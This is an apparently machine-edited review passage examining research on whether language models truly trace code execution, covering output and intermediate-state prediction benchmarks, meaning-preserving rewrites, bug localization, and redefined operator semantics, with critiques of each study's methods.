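Only GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 improved greatly on the questions when they wrote out their steps. The Claude and DeepSeek models scored between 61 and 68 percent with or without the steps, and Qwen-3 did badly in both cases. If output prediction generally encouraged shortcuts, the Claude and DeepSeek models should have improved greatly too.

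The need to answer at once probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 did worse on intermediate values than on final outputs. A model answering at once has only a fixed number of layers to trace the program's run, but the final output usually comes later in the run than an intermediate value. This limit should therefore have hurt the outputs at least as much, yet GPT-5's output score was only three points lower without written steps. GPT-5 and o3 are reasoning models, which can work through a problem privately before they answer, and the paper doesn't give their reasoning settings or the prompt for the intermediate questions. If the models reasoned privately about the outputs but not about the intermediate questions, or misunderstood what kind of answer those questions required, the gap would be weak evidence of how they arrived at the outputs.

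Part of the gap that remains even when the models write out their steps may come from the questions themselves. With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models scored between 63 and 68 percent on the questions, though their strict output scores ranged from 34 to 88 percent. Models that differ so much at predicting outputs should also differ at tracing. The most likely explanation is that many of them missed the same third of the questions, some of which may be ambiguous or have wrong answers despite the experts' checks. For instance, a question about "the third iteration" is unclear when one loop runs inside another.

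Dividing GPT-5's published RCS by its strict output score gives its accuracy on the questions for problems where it got every output right. Without written steps, this was 18.8 percent, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 18.96 percent. With steps, it was 63.4 percent, compared with 64.93 percent overall. If GPT-5 got its outputs by tracing, and the questions measured tracing well, it should have done better on the questions for those problems. The lack of improvement is equally consistent with superficial execution and with unreliable questions.

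All the strict output scores correspond to fractions with a denominator of 91 (84.62 percent is 77 out of 91). A test with 60 problems can't produce these scores, so it is unclear exactly what Gao and colleagues averaged over.

The eight models scored about the same on all four kinds of question. Without written steps, they averaged 44 percent on arithmetic, 45 on logic, 46 on state and 47 on boundaries. With steps, all four averages were between 66 and 69 percent, and boundary questions again had the highest. But a typical question belongs to two kinds at once, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. CoRE's boundary questions also don't have to include an input for which `>=` and `>` give different results, so the scores don't show that models handle such inputs well.

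### Code in a familiar style

Gao and colleagues also report that models usually did best on code written by models from the same company. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.18 percent on programs that OpenAI's models had written. Most models did second best on OpenAI's code, which suggests this code was also somewhat easier to follow.

If models predict outputs better when the code's style is familiar, that would support the view that they track meaning less reliably when it is unfamiliar. But the researchers kept only programs that passed their tests, so the programs from each company's models come from problems those models could solve. A model may predict outputs better on such problems because it understands the problem, not because the style is familiar. Separating these explanations would require comparing programs that different companies' models wrote for exactly the same problems.

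The strict score can also make models look more sensitive to style than they are. Each CoRE problem has about four programs with eight inputs each, which makes about 33 predictions. A model that got 99.5 percent of its predictions right, with errors scattered at random, would still fail about 15 percent of the problems.

### Stopping a longer run halfway

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) describes a harder test with newer models. The test has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has four tasks. The model predicts the program's final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. It also predicts the values of several variables partway through a loop in the longer run, and again just after the loop ends.

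The researchers tested some of the models both with reasoning on and with it off or set to the minimum. They allowed no tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
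| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

With little or no reasoning, the models got far fewer outputs right as well as fewer states, as expected if they need reasoning to work out the answers. In CoRE, by contrast, GPT-5's outputs barely changed. Formatting errors can't explain much of the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the required answer format in only 55 of 1,553 answers with minimal reasoning and 18 of 1,600 with full reasoning.

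Even with reasoning, every model did worse on the states than on the final output of the same run. One reason is that a state task requires several values and counts as wrong if any of them is wrong. Another is that a model can sometimes calculate the output without tracing the run. For example, one loop reads a 1,002-character string that repeats "01" and adds a number to a total for each character. The 0s add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and every 1 adds 2. A model that uses this pattern can compute 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502 directly. It would get the output right but might give the wrong values for two other variables after pass 501.

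Someone who finds such a formula arguably understands the loop better than someone who works through a thousand steps. So a correct output with wrong intermediate states isn't always a sign of superficial matching. The model may have worked out the pattern from this particular code, or it may only have recognised a familiar-looking problem, and accuracy scores can't show which.

The drop from short to long runs also reflects more than length. For the Python programs, switching to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. But longer inputs also bring bigger numbers, different branches and longer answers. When the researchers compared Python runs within the same kind of task and adjusted for the amount of data in memory, doubling the length of the trace raised the odds of an error by about 5 percent, which is within statistical noise.

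The hardest cases took a single routine from a real software library, one that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and ran it on 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 6 of 120 tasks right, all of them final outputs, and no other model or setting got any right. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 99 percent on CRUXEval extends to harder code.

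### Can complexity predict the mistakes?

Complicated code might explain errors that long runs alone don't. The best-known measure of how hard code is to follow is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one. The counting function has a complexity of 3, because it has one loop and one condition.

Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether such measures could predict which programs language models get wrong. They ran Python programs from a large public collection on generated inputs. They then showed five models a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. The wrong outputs came from the same program on other inputs, so a model couldn't reject them just for looking out of place.

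For each item, the researchers calculated about 300 measures, including code length, number of branches and the frequency of low-level instructions. They trained a classifier on these measures to predict whether a model would judge the item correctly. Its AUC averaged 0.63, even after they narrowed the measures to the most useful 17 or so, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The clearest signal was length, with models doing slightly worse on longer programs. A small language model trained to make the same prediction from the raw code, input and proposed output reached 0.86.

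Mächtle and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes follow regularities that human measures mostly miss. The regularities seem well supported for their task, but the comparison between 0.63 and 0.86 isn't entirely fair. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3, one of the five models, rejected about half of the correct outputs and accepted very few wrong ones. Whether the proposed output was correct would therefore be enough to predict Llama's mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.79. The trained predictor saw the output alongside the code and could partly infer whether it was correct, whereas measures of code length and branching don't take the output into account. Some of the predictor's advantage therefore probably comes from judging the output rather than from recognizing which programs are hard.

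Other researchers have found that models do much worse on more complex code. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, used nine measures to sort problems into a simpler and a more complex group. Ten models did an average of 36 percent worse at predicting outputs in the complex group. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 94 percent of simple functions right and 53 percent of complex ones.

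In both studies, though, the complex code came from different sources than the simple code. Liu and colleagues' complex problems came from real projects, with unfamiliar libraries and elaborate data structures, while every program from the older benchmarks fell into the simpler group. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues took all their most complex functions from two collections of harder problems. They also report 76 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama on 46 CRUXEval functions, which is hard to reconcile with the 46 percent that Gu and colleagues measured on the full benchmark for a version nearly five times as large.

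Complexity is much less strongly associated with errors among programs from the same source. When the researchers behind the October 2026 benchmark looked separately at each model, source and task, more complex programs were clearly associated with more errors in only 12 of the 94 comparisons they could make. So complexity measures may separate textbook exercises from real projects but be nearly useless for ranking programs of the same type. They also don't reflect the details that determine what happens in a particular run. The counting function has a complexity of 3 whether its list has three items or three thousand, and whether its condition uses `>=` or `>`.

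## Rewriting code without changing what it does

Two programs usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model does worse on one of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a program with a rewritten version that behaves identically. If a model follows what the code does when it runs, its answer should be the same for both versions. A different answer means that something other than the program's behaviour affected it.

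### One function in three forms

```python
def count_at_least(items, limit):      # original
    count = 0
    for x in items:
        if x >= limit:
            count = count + 1
    return count

def f(a, b):                           # new names
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if d >= b:
            c = c + 1
    return c

def count_at_least(items, limit):      # "while" loop
    count = 0
    i = 0
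    while i < len(items):
        x = items[i]
        if x >= limit:
            count = count + 1
        i = i + 1
    return count
```

All three functions return 2 for the list 3, 5, 7 and the limit 5, and they agree on every other list of numbers. A model that gets the first one right by reading its name can't get the second one right that way.

Identical answers don't show that a model traces the code, because it may recognise the same familiar algorithm in all three versions. Different answers are more informative, but even a model that traces the code can make mistakes, and some rewrites give it more to trace. On this input, the first two functions take 11 steps and the third takes 18, so a drop in accuracy of a few points after a loop rewrite is compatible with tracing. Renaming adds no steps, so a drop after renaming needs another explanation.

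### Finishing a flipped branch

An early study of this kind, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested code completion. The researchers took solutions to programming exercises, rewrote them, and cut the original and the rewritten version off at the same place. They asked a model to finish both, then ran the results against tests. Their five rewrites covered three concepts:

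- **Control flow:** swapping the two branches of an `if`-`else` and negating the condition, or swapping two blocks of code that don't depend on each other.
- **Data flow:** when a program stores a second value under an old variable name, giving that second value a new name.
- **Names:** replacing variable names with random strings, or shuffling the existing names among the variables.

In one exercise, the program must find the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. At each step, the solution compares two neighbouring numbers. If the left number is greater, it adds that number, and otherwise it adds the right one. In the flipped version, the condition uses `<=` instead of `>`, so the first branch has to add the right number. StarCoder, an open model, wrote the same two branches in the same order for both versions, so the flipped program added the smaller number every time.

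Hooda and colleagues measured how often a rewrite turned a success into a failure or the reverse, leaving out exercises that a model failed both before and after the rewrite. Flipping branches changed 6 to 25 percent of outcomes on two collections of simpler exercises and 15 to 33 percent on contest problems. Of the eleven models in their results table, GPT-4 had the lowest figure in both cases. Swapping independent blocks had the smallest effect, changing 2 to 13 percent of outcomes.

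For StarCoder, they also compared the results with the model's training data, where `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Changing `>` to `<=` lowered the success rate by 16.9 percentage points, while the opposite change lowered it by only 1.5. Two other pairs of operators showed the same pattern. If StarCoder had applied the rule for each operator, the direction of the change shouldn't have mattered much. This is good evidence that it relied on familiar conditions, at least when writing code. But these models are from 2023 and completed the code without first writing out any reasoning.

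### Unrolled loops

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, returned to output prediction. They tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the larger Qwen3-Coder, and two leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Besides renaming variables, swapping branches and turning `for` loops into `while` loops, they mirrored comparisons (changing `n % 2 == 0` to `0 == n % 2`) and partly unrolled loops, taking the last one or two passes out of the loop and writing them after it.

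In one example, a function starts with a one-item collection called `arr` and adds numbers to it `while len(arr) < n`. If `n` is 1, the loop never runs, because 1 is not less than 1. Qwen2.5-Coder wrongly predicted that it would run once. SemCoder, a model trained to describe execution in words, got it right. After the researchers renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models got it wrong.

The table gives the percentage of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, whose output the models predicted correctly.

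| Model | Original | Renamed | `for` to `while` | Partly unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2 | 38.0 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.4 | 9.4 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

Unrolling loops seems to be by far the most damaging rewrite, lowering scores by up to 70 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the strongest models are fragile.

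The large drop after unrolling may be partly due to how the programs were counted. All nine models kept between 24 and 33 percent of their original score, although those scores ranged from 33 to 100 percent. If unrolled code were that hard to follow, the weak models should have lost a larger share of their score than the strong ones. The percentages refer to the whole collection, and many programs may have no loop that this method can unroll. If only about 30 percent of them had an unrolled version and the rest counted as failures, Gemini 3's 29.6 percent would be almost a perfect score. The published tables don't show how many programs each rewrite applied to, so the drop of 70 points isn't good evidence of fragility. The same problem could affect the figures for `while` loops and swapped branches. Chen and colleagues compared matched loops, which gives better evidence that unrolling makes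 code harder, and found a much smaller difference.

Renaming applies to nearly every program, as GPT-5.2's score of 98.5 percent confirms. Eight of the nine models did better after renaming, but this may also come from the scoring, because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program and may have given a model credit for getting either one right. The exception is Gemini 3, which dropped to 68.1 percent, and missing programs can't explain that drop.

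### Right answers with wrong explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the explanations that accompanied correct predictions on the original LiveCodeBench programs. The experts didn't know which model had written each explanation, and they gave each one three labels, which determined whether its reasoning counted as sound. The share of correct predictions that came with flawed reasoning was 55 percent for Llama 3.2, 50 percent for Mistral, 45 percent for CodeGemma and 43 percent for GraniteCode. It was 16 percent for SemCoder, 10 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 percent for Qwen3-Coder, and 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

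In the paper's own figures, flawed explanations almost disappear in the strongest models. At least for that kind of error, this makes it hard to believe the paper's argument that larger models and more code won't fix the underlying problem. The paper points out that those models may have seen the benchmark in training, but remembering an answer wouldn't by itself produce a sound explanation of it.

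The experts may have been too generous to the small models. In one published example of supposedly sound reasoning, Llama 3.2 is asked to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It correctly answers 7, but it lists only six numbers, leaving out 3. In another, GraniteCode is asked whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". After learning that its first answer, `True`, was wrong, it gives the only remaining answer, `False`, but its explanation says the words' first letters are "an" instead of "aa".

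In both cases, the model gave its answer before its explanation. An explanation written afterwards can show that a model has misunderstood the code, but it can't show how the model arrived at the answer.

### Taking the names away

If a model relies on names, removing them should lower its performance more on some tasks than on others. Le and colleagues, who describe structure and names as two separate channels, tested this by keeping the structure and replacing the names in four ways. They used neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings of characters that are hard to tell apart, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

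Replacing the names in code hurt summaries much more when the original names were descriptive. On ClassEval, a collection of Python classes (bundles of related functions and data), GPT-4o's score for describing whole classes fell from 87 to 59 out of 100. It recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the names were replaced it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On LiveCodeBench, where the typical variable name has about two characters, its score fell only from 73 to 70.

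This doesn't show that GPT-4o misunderstood what the code did. A summary should include the program's purpose, and names are legitimate evidence of that. A person who saw only the rules for updating a grid could also miss that the grid belongs to a game. People also depend on names when they read code. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found in 2019 that programmers take longer to understand code with shorter names.

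Output prediction is a fairer test, because the names in the code don't affect its output. The next table shows first-attempt accuracy, in percent, averaged across GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 |
| Neutral placeholders | 81 | 83 |
| Strings that look alike | 76 | 76 |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 83 | 81 |
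| Misleading names | 81 | 87 |

Le and colleagues used only 37 ClassEval and 96 LiveCodeBench programs, chosen for their complexity, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences don't fit the idea that models get meaning mainly from names, because misleading names did the least harm on LiveCodeBench when they should have done the most. The strings that look alike did the most harm there. They remove clues about meaning, but they also make the variables hard to tell apart, which would cause trouble even for a reader who ignored what the names meant.

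A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that names matter. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that led to different outputs, then counted how often a model still returned the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with strings that look alike and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did it on these programs. The original names apparently helped two of the models recall memorised answers.

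Benchmark scores on well-known programs can therefore partly reflect recall. Le and colleagues recommend testing models with new inputs as well as new names, and have published a renamed version of ClassEval. But a fixed set of renamed programs can also end up in training data, so it would be safer to generate new inputs and names for each test.

### Finding a bug and losing it again

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, used a task closer to everyday programming. They planted simple one-line bugs in 1,307 Python and Java programs, gave ten models the code with a description of what it should do, and asked which line was wrong. Whenever a model found the bug, they rewrote the program without fixing the bug and asked the same model again. All the variations together made 750,013 tasks, in programs that averaged 250 lines.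 After the rewrites, the models failed to find the same bug in 78 percent of cases.

Some rewrites hurt the models' performance more than others. The models still found 29 percent of the bugs after misleading changes to variable names, 26 percent after misleading comments, and 20 percent after the researchers inserted dead code, which never runs or has no effect on the result. The models also found fewer bugs when the researchers applied the same kind of change eight times instead of once. The share fell from 43 to 29 percent in Python and from 16 to 9 percent in Java.

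The headline figure of 78 percent is less secure than these comparisons, because Haroon and colleagues report no second attempt on unchanged code. Without one, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from rewriting and how much from chance. Most of the models found fewer than 40 percent of the bugs in the original programs. If a model had a 25 percent chance of finding any given bug, and its attempts were independent, then a second attempt on the same code would miss 75 percent of the bugs it found the first time. Real models are more consistent than that, because some bugs are easier to find than others.

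The researchers may also have misjudged their main example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a planted bug in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. After the researchers added a misleading comment and changed two names, the model instead blamed the line `result.append(list())`, and they counted this as an error. But as printed, that line stores an empty list where a finished arrangement of queens belongs. The model may have found a second, genuine bug, though the paper shows only part of the program.

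### The same test with reasoning models

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026), Daxerer, Glock and colleagues ran a similar test on three reasoning models: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the 27-billion-parameter open model Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 one-line bugs in 144 solutions to LeetCode programming exercises and made 3,022 rewritten versions. Tests confirmed that each bug caused the same failure before and after the rewrite, and that repairing it made the rewritten program pass. Each model tried every case twice.

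Without running any code, the models found 98.2 to 99.9 percent of the bugs in the original programs and 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the rewritten ones. Sol 6.1 scored 99.9 percent on both. Neither shortening variable names to single letters nor adding dead code and irrelevant comments made a clear difference to any model's score, although the additions typically made the programs five times as long. The differences in score ranged from −1.0 to +0.1 percentage points, within statistical noise.

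The two rewrites that restructured loops and conditions did lower accuracy, by 2.1 to 3.8 points for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8. Even on these rewrites, the published counts imply that Luna 6 lost only about 4 percent of the bugs it had found in both attempts on the original program. Daxerer and colleagues give three possible reasons why the earlier study found a much larger loss: its programs were much longer, most of its models were older, and it retested only bugs that a model had already found.

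The LeetCode solutions typically had between 8 and 19 lines, depending on their difficulty, so these results are weak evidence about programs of 250 lines, where length may matter a great deal. The models may also have known the exercises from training. A model that remembers the standard solution could spot a wrong line by comparison, without tracing the code, even if the variables have been renamed. The researchers also didn't try misleading names or comments that contradict the code, which confused the older models that Abdelsalam and colleagues tested.

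Strong models may still handle heavier rewriting better than weaker ones. Daxerer and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Daxerer in which two models tried to repair bugs in 16 programs whose names and structure had been disguised. Without running the code, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 91 percent of attempts and Qwen 3.6 in 78 percent.

The errors that Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made on restructured code had a pattern. The rewrites turned conditions such as `x >= limit` into double negations:

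```python
if not (not (x >= limit)):
```

The two negations cancel out, so the condition works as before. Yet in about 70 percent of the new errors, the models blamed one of these conditions, which made up less than 8 percent of the lines. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that the code contained a planted bug, and some of the planted bugs were an added or missing `not`, so a double negation resembled what the models were looking for. Working out the condition's value would have shown that it was not the bug. When the researchers let the models run the code and encouraged them to, the gap between original and rewritten programs shrank to at most 0.1 points.

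## Keeping the text and changing the rules of the language

The reverse of a meaning-preserving rewrite keeps the familiar symbols but gives them new meanings. If `+` now means subtraction, a model that relies on familiar patterns will output 7 for `5 + 2`, while one that follows the new rule will output 3. In ordinary code, the two would usually give the same answer. Jin and Rinard also changed the meanings of commands, but only as a control for their probes, and their model never saw the new rules.

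### Swapped Python functions

An early version of the test used a trick that Python allows. The built-in function `len` returns the length of a list and `print` displays something on the screen, but a program can exchange the two names:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

If the first line of a program swaps the names `print` and `len`, a function that displays the length of `x` must call `len(print(x))`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) found that language models still preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

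Researchers took 1,000 functions from public GitHub repositories and added a line above each that swapped two of the built-in functions it used. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the original function body, which was now wrong, and to a corrected one. Every model tested this way gave the wrong body a higher probability. This tendency was stronger in the larger GPT-3 and OPT models, while size made little difference among most models trained mainly on code. The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, but two Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4 percent.

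The probabilities are weak evidence about whether the models understand code. The original functions were public, so the models may have memorised some of them, and larger models generally memorise more. An ordinary function body is also a reasonable prediction after a strange first line, because people almost never write code like this. These explanations account less well for the chat results. Exchanging two names is a normal assignment in Python, so a model that applied the language's rules would have chosen the corrected version.

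### A small language with written rules

Later researchers changed the language itself. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (ICML 2026) describes PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that gives a model a program and the formal rules for running it. The programs are in a small C-like language that has whole numbers, assignments, `if` and `while`, but no functions or lists. The 162 human-written programs typically have 19 lines, and random letters replace any helpful variable names.

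The benchmark has two versions of the rules. In the "small-step" version, each rule describes one tiny step of a run. This is the rule for adding two numbers:

```
        v3 = v1 + v2
   ----------------------
    ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩  →  v3
```

The part above the line is a condition, and the part below is what happens if the condition holds. The symbol σ stands for the program state. The rule means that the expression `v1 + v2` turns into the sum of the two numbers. Other rules first reduce each side of the `+` to a number, so `(1 + 1) + 1` becomes `2 + 1` and then 3. Defining the whole language takes 78 such rules. The other version, written for a tool called the K framework, uses coarser steps and has only 36 rules.

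The researchers altered the language in two ways. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The other replaces the operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols, taken from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script and defined only in the rules.

The three tasks are to predict the final values of all variables, list the rules needed to evaluate a single statement, and write out the full execution trace with the rule and the program state at every step.

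### One loop under two sets of rules

Here is a short loop in this language:

```c
int n;
n = 1;
while (n > 3) {
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

| What runs | Ordinary rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `n > 3` | 1 is not greater than 3, so the loop ends | 1 is less than 3, so the body runs |
| `n = (n - 1)` | – | n becomes 2 |
| `n > 3` | – | 2 is less than 3, so the body runs |
| `n = (n - 1)` | – | n becomes 3 |
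| `n > 3` | – | 3 is not less than 3, so the loop ends |
| Final value of n | 1 | 3 |

The ICML paper changes the symbols in its programs along with the rules, so its description of the programs as "syntactically identical" before and after is misleading. The researchers start from a normal program, here one with `n < 3` and `n + 1`, and swap its symbols so that it does exactly the same thing under the new rules as the original did under the old ones. This makes the comparison fairer, because with the original text many loops would never start or never end.

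However, the swap doesn't test decision boundaries, where the two values are equal. In that case, `>=` and `<=` are both true and `>` and `<` are both false, so a model that ignores the swap will still get the comparison right.

### From 98 percent to 7

The table shows the percentage of human-written programs for which each of five reasoning models predicted all the final values correctly. The last column gives the score for the same swap with the K rules.

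| Model | Ordinary rules, small-step | Unknown symbols, small-step | Swap, small-step | Swap, K rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

The models could read the notation. Beforehand, the researchers had them match rules to descriptions in plain English, with five options per question, and most scored close to 100 percent even on the swapped rules. They understood the rules one at a time but often didn't apply them when running a program.

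QwQ's two swap scores are the oddest result. On the same programs with the same new meanings, it got 7 percent right with the small-step rules and 71 percent with the rules written the other way. QwQ can evidently set aside the usual meanings, so the 7 percent can't be a fixed limit on its ability. It may have missed the changes among the 78 small-step rules, where three separate rules deal with addition and only one does the arithmetic. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

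The models also had to notice the change. The prompt included instructions to use only the supplied rules and assume they were correct, but it didn't mention that familiar symbols had new meanings. A worked example apparently did show one change, since it gave 33 as the result of `a - b` for 10 and 23. A person skimming dozens of formal rules could easily miss the new meanings too. The benchmark therefore measures how carefully a model reads definitions as well as whether it can follow them.

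### Why unknown symbols are easier

A model has to look for the definition of an unknown symbol, but it can apply the usual meaning to a redefined `-` and get a plausible number. Nothing in the rest of the run necessarily reveals the mistake. The shape of a program also shows what some unknown symbols mean. For instance, a symbol before a condition in brackets and a block of statements is probably `if` or `while`.

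Models typically split rare characters into several tokens, which might have made the unknown symbols artificially hard. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each took up a single token. Its scores dropped by one or two points.

The difference between the two alterations is clearer with chain of thought. The next table gives the average score of four models that don't reason by default, again on human-written programs with small-step rules.

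| | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 28 | 70 |
| Unknown symbols | 12 | 37 |
| Swapped operators | 5 | 3 |

Writing out the steps doesn't help if the model treats `n - 1` as subtraction in the first step and then carries the wrong value through the rest of the run. Chain of thought could fix this only if the model also used it to look up the operator's new meaning. The more successful reasoning models presumably do something like that.

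### Single rules and complete traces

The swap lowered scores much less when models only had to list the rules for one statement. With the small-step rules, QwQ fell from 49 to 44 percent, and no model lost more than 9 points. With the K rules, some models lost more, and o3-mini fell from 93 to 65 percent.

A model can often do this task without using the new meanings. To evaluate `n = (n + 1)`, it has to list the rules for looking up `n`, for `+` and for assignment, and this list is the same whatever `+` computes. An operator's meaning matters mainly in conditions, where the result of the comparison determines which rule applies. So the small drops don't show that the models used the new meanings.

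Full traces were by far the hardest task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35 percent, with small-step rules under both alterations. It scored 32 percent with ordinary meanings, so the altered symbols can't explain its low scores. A typical human-written program takes 20 steps, and a single wrong rule number or value makes the whole trace count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got 95 percent of the steps right would complete only about 36 percent of such traces. Gemini may therefore have got nearly every step right, though it could also have failed many traces by misusing one common rule.

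### Programs of 800 lines

Gemini's scores were no longer near-perfect on larger programs. The researchers used a fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid programs, to produce 165 programs with a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested loops. They tested only the three best models on these programs. The results below are for final values under the small-step rules.

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Unknown symbols | Swap |
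|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 69 | 47 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57 | 55 | 23 | 17 |
| QwQ 32B | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Even with ordinary meanings, the scores were much lower than on short programs, so size is a problem in itself. Supplying the rules didn't help any of the three models, although it had helped Gemini and QwQ on the short programs.

Occasional lapses in applying the new rules could explain the further drop under the swap. A typical run of the random programs executes 86 assignments, compared with 9 in the human-written ones. If Gemini applied the old meanings on about one assignment in 150, that alone would lower its score from 69 to 39 percent on the random programs, but by only about 6 points on the short human-written ones. This is a rough estimate, since the random programs also contain longer expressions.

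Here, unknown symbols were almost as harmful as the swap. They roughly double the length of the program in tokens, and a model has to remember or look up every keyword for hundreds of lines.

### Knowing the old rules too well

The title of the ICML paper contrasts semantics with priors, meaning what a model has picked up in training. But the rule that `+` adds two numbers is part of the ordinary semantics of C, wherever the model learned it. In the loop above, a model that ignores the swap and answers 1 has given the answer that the ordinary rules require. In *PLSemanticsBench*, an earlier version of the paper, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked failed answers by hand and found that the main cause was that the models kept using the familiar meanings of the operators.

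QwQ got 93 percent of the normal programs right without being given any rules, so its 7 percent is a sign of strong habits, not of an inability to run ordinary code. The swap can't show whether those habits amount to a full grasp of the ordinary rules.

The successes are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 98 percent of the short programs correctly by rules that contradict almost all the code in its training data. It couldn't have done this just by recalling how code with these symbols usually behaves. Gemini may have translated each program back into normal symbols and then run it in the usual way, but it would still have had to find and apply the new definitions. One such model is enough to refute the idea that language models in general can't follow rules that conflict with their training. All eleven models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the weaker scores are little evidence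 about current ones.

Following redefinitions also matters in practice, because many languages let programmers give operators new meanings. The ICML paper includes a class, written in ordinary Python, whose `+` subtracts. Adding 10 and 3 with it gives 7, so a model that answers 13 is wrong.

### Will the program stop with an error?

Long answers give a model many chances to make mistakes, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked for much shorter ones in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The models had to predict whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule that describes the error. The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each, every version with a different error: a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero,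 a remainder operation with a zero divisor, or the use of an undeclared variable.

They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the human-written programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points under the swap and 32 points with unknown symbols. In the ICML study, the swap caused the larger drop.

The choice of errors probably explains this. The swap doesn't change `break`, `continue` or the remainder operator `%`, and undeclared variables don't depend on operators. Only division by zero looks different, because `*` now means division. A model that ignored the swap would miss that error but could still get the other four kinds and the valid programs right, for a score of about 83 percent. The three strongest models scored 97 to 99 percent under ordinary rules and 71 to 81 percent under the swap, so they may well have ignored it. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy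 on division by zero fell under the swap.

The unknown symbols, by contrast, disguise four of the five errors, so the larger drop doesn't show that unknown symbols are generally harder than swapped operators.

On the random programs, the same three models scored 25 to 34 points lower with the swap. Missing every division by zero would not explain a drop that large. However, the scoring is strict. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but was marked wrong for citing rule 24 instead of rule 23.

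### Languages that almost nobody uses

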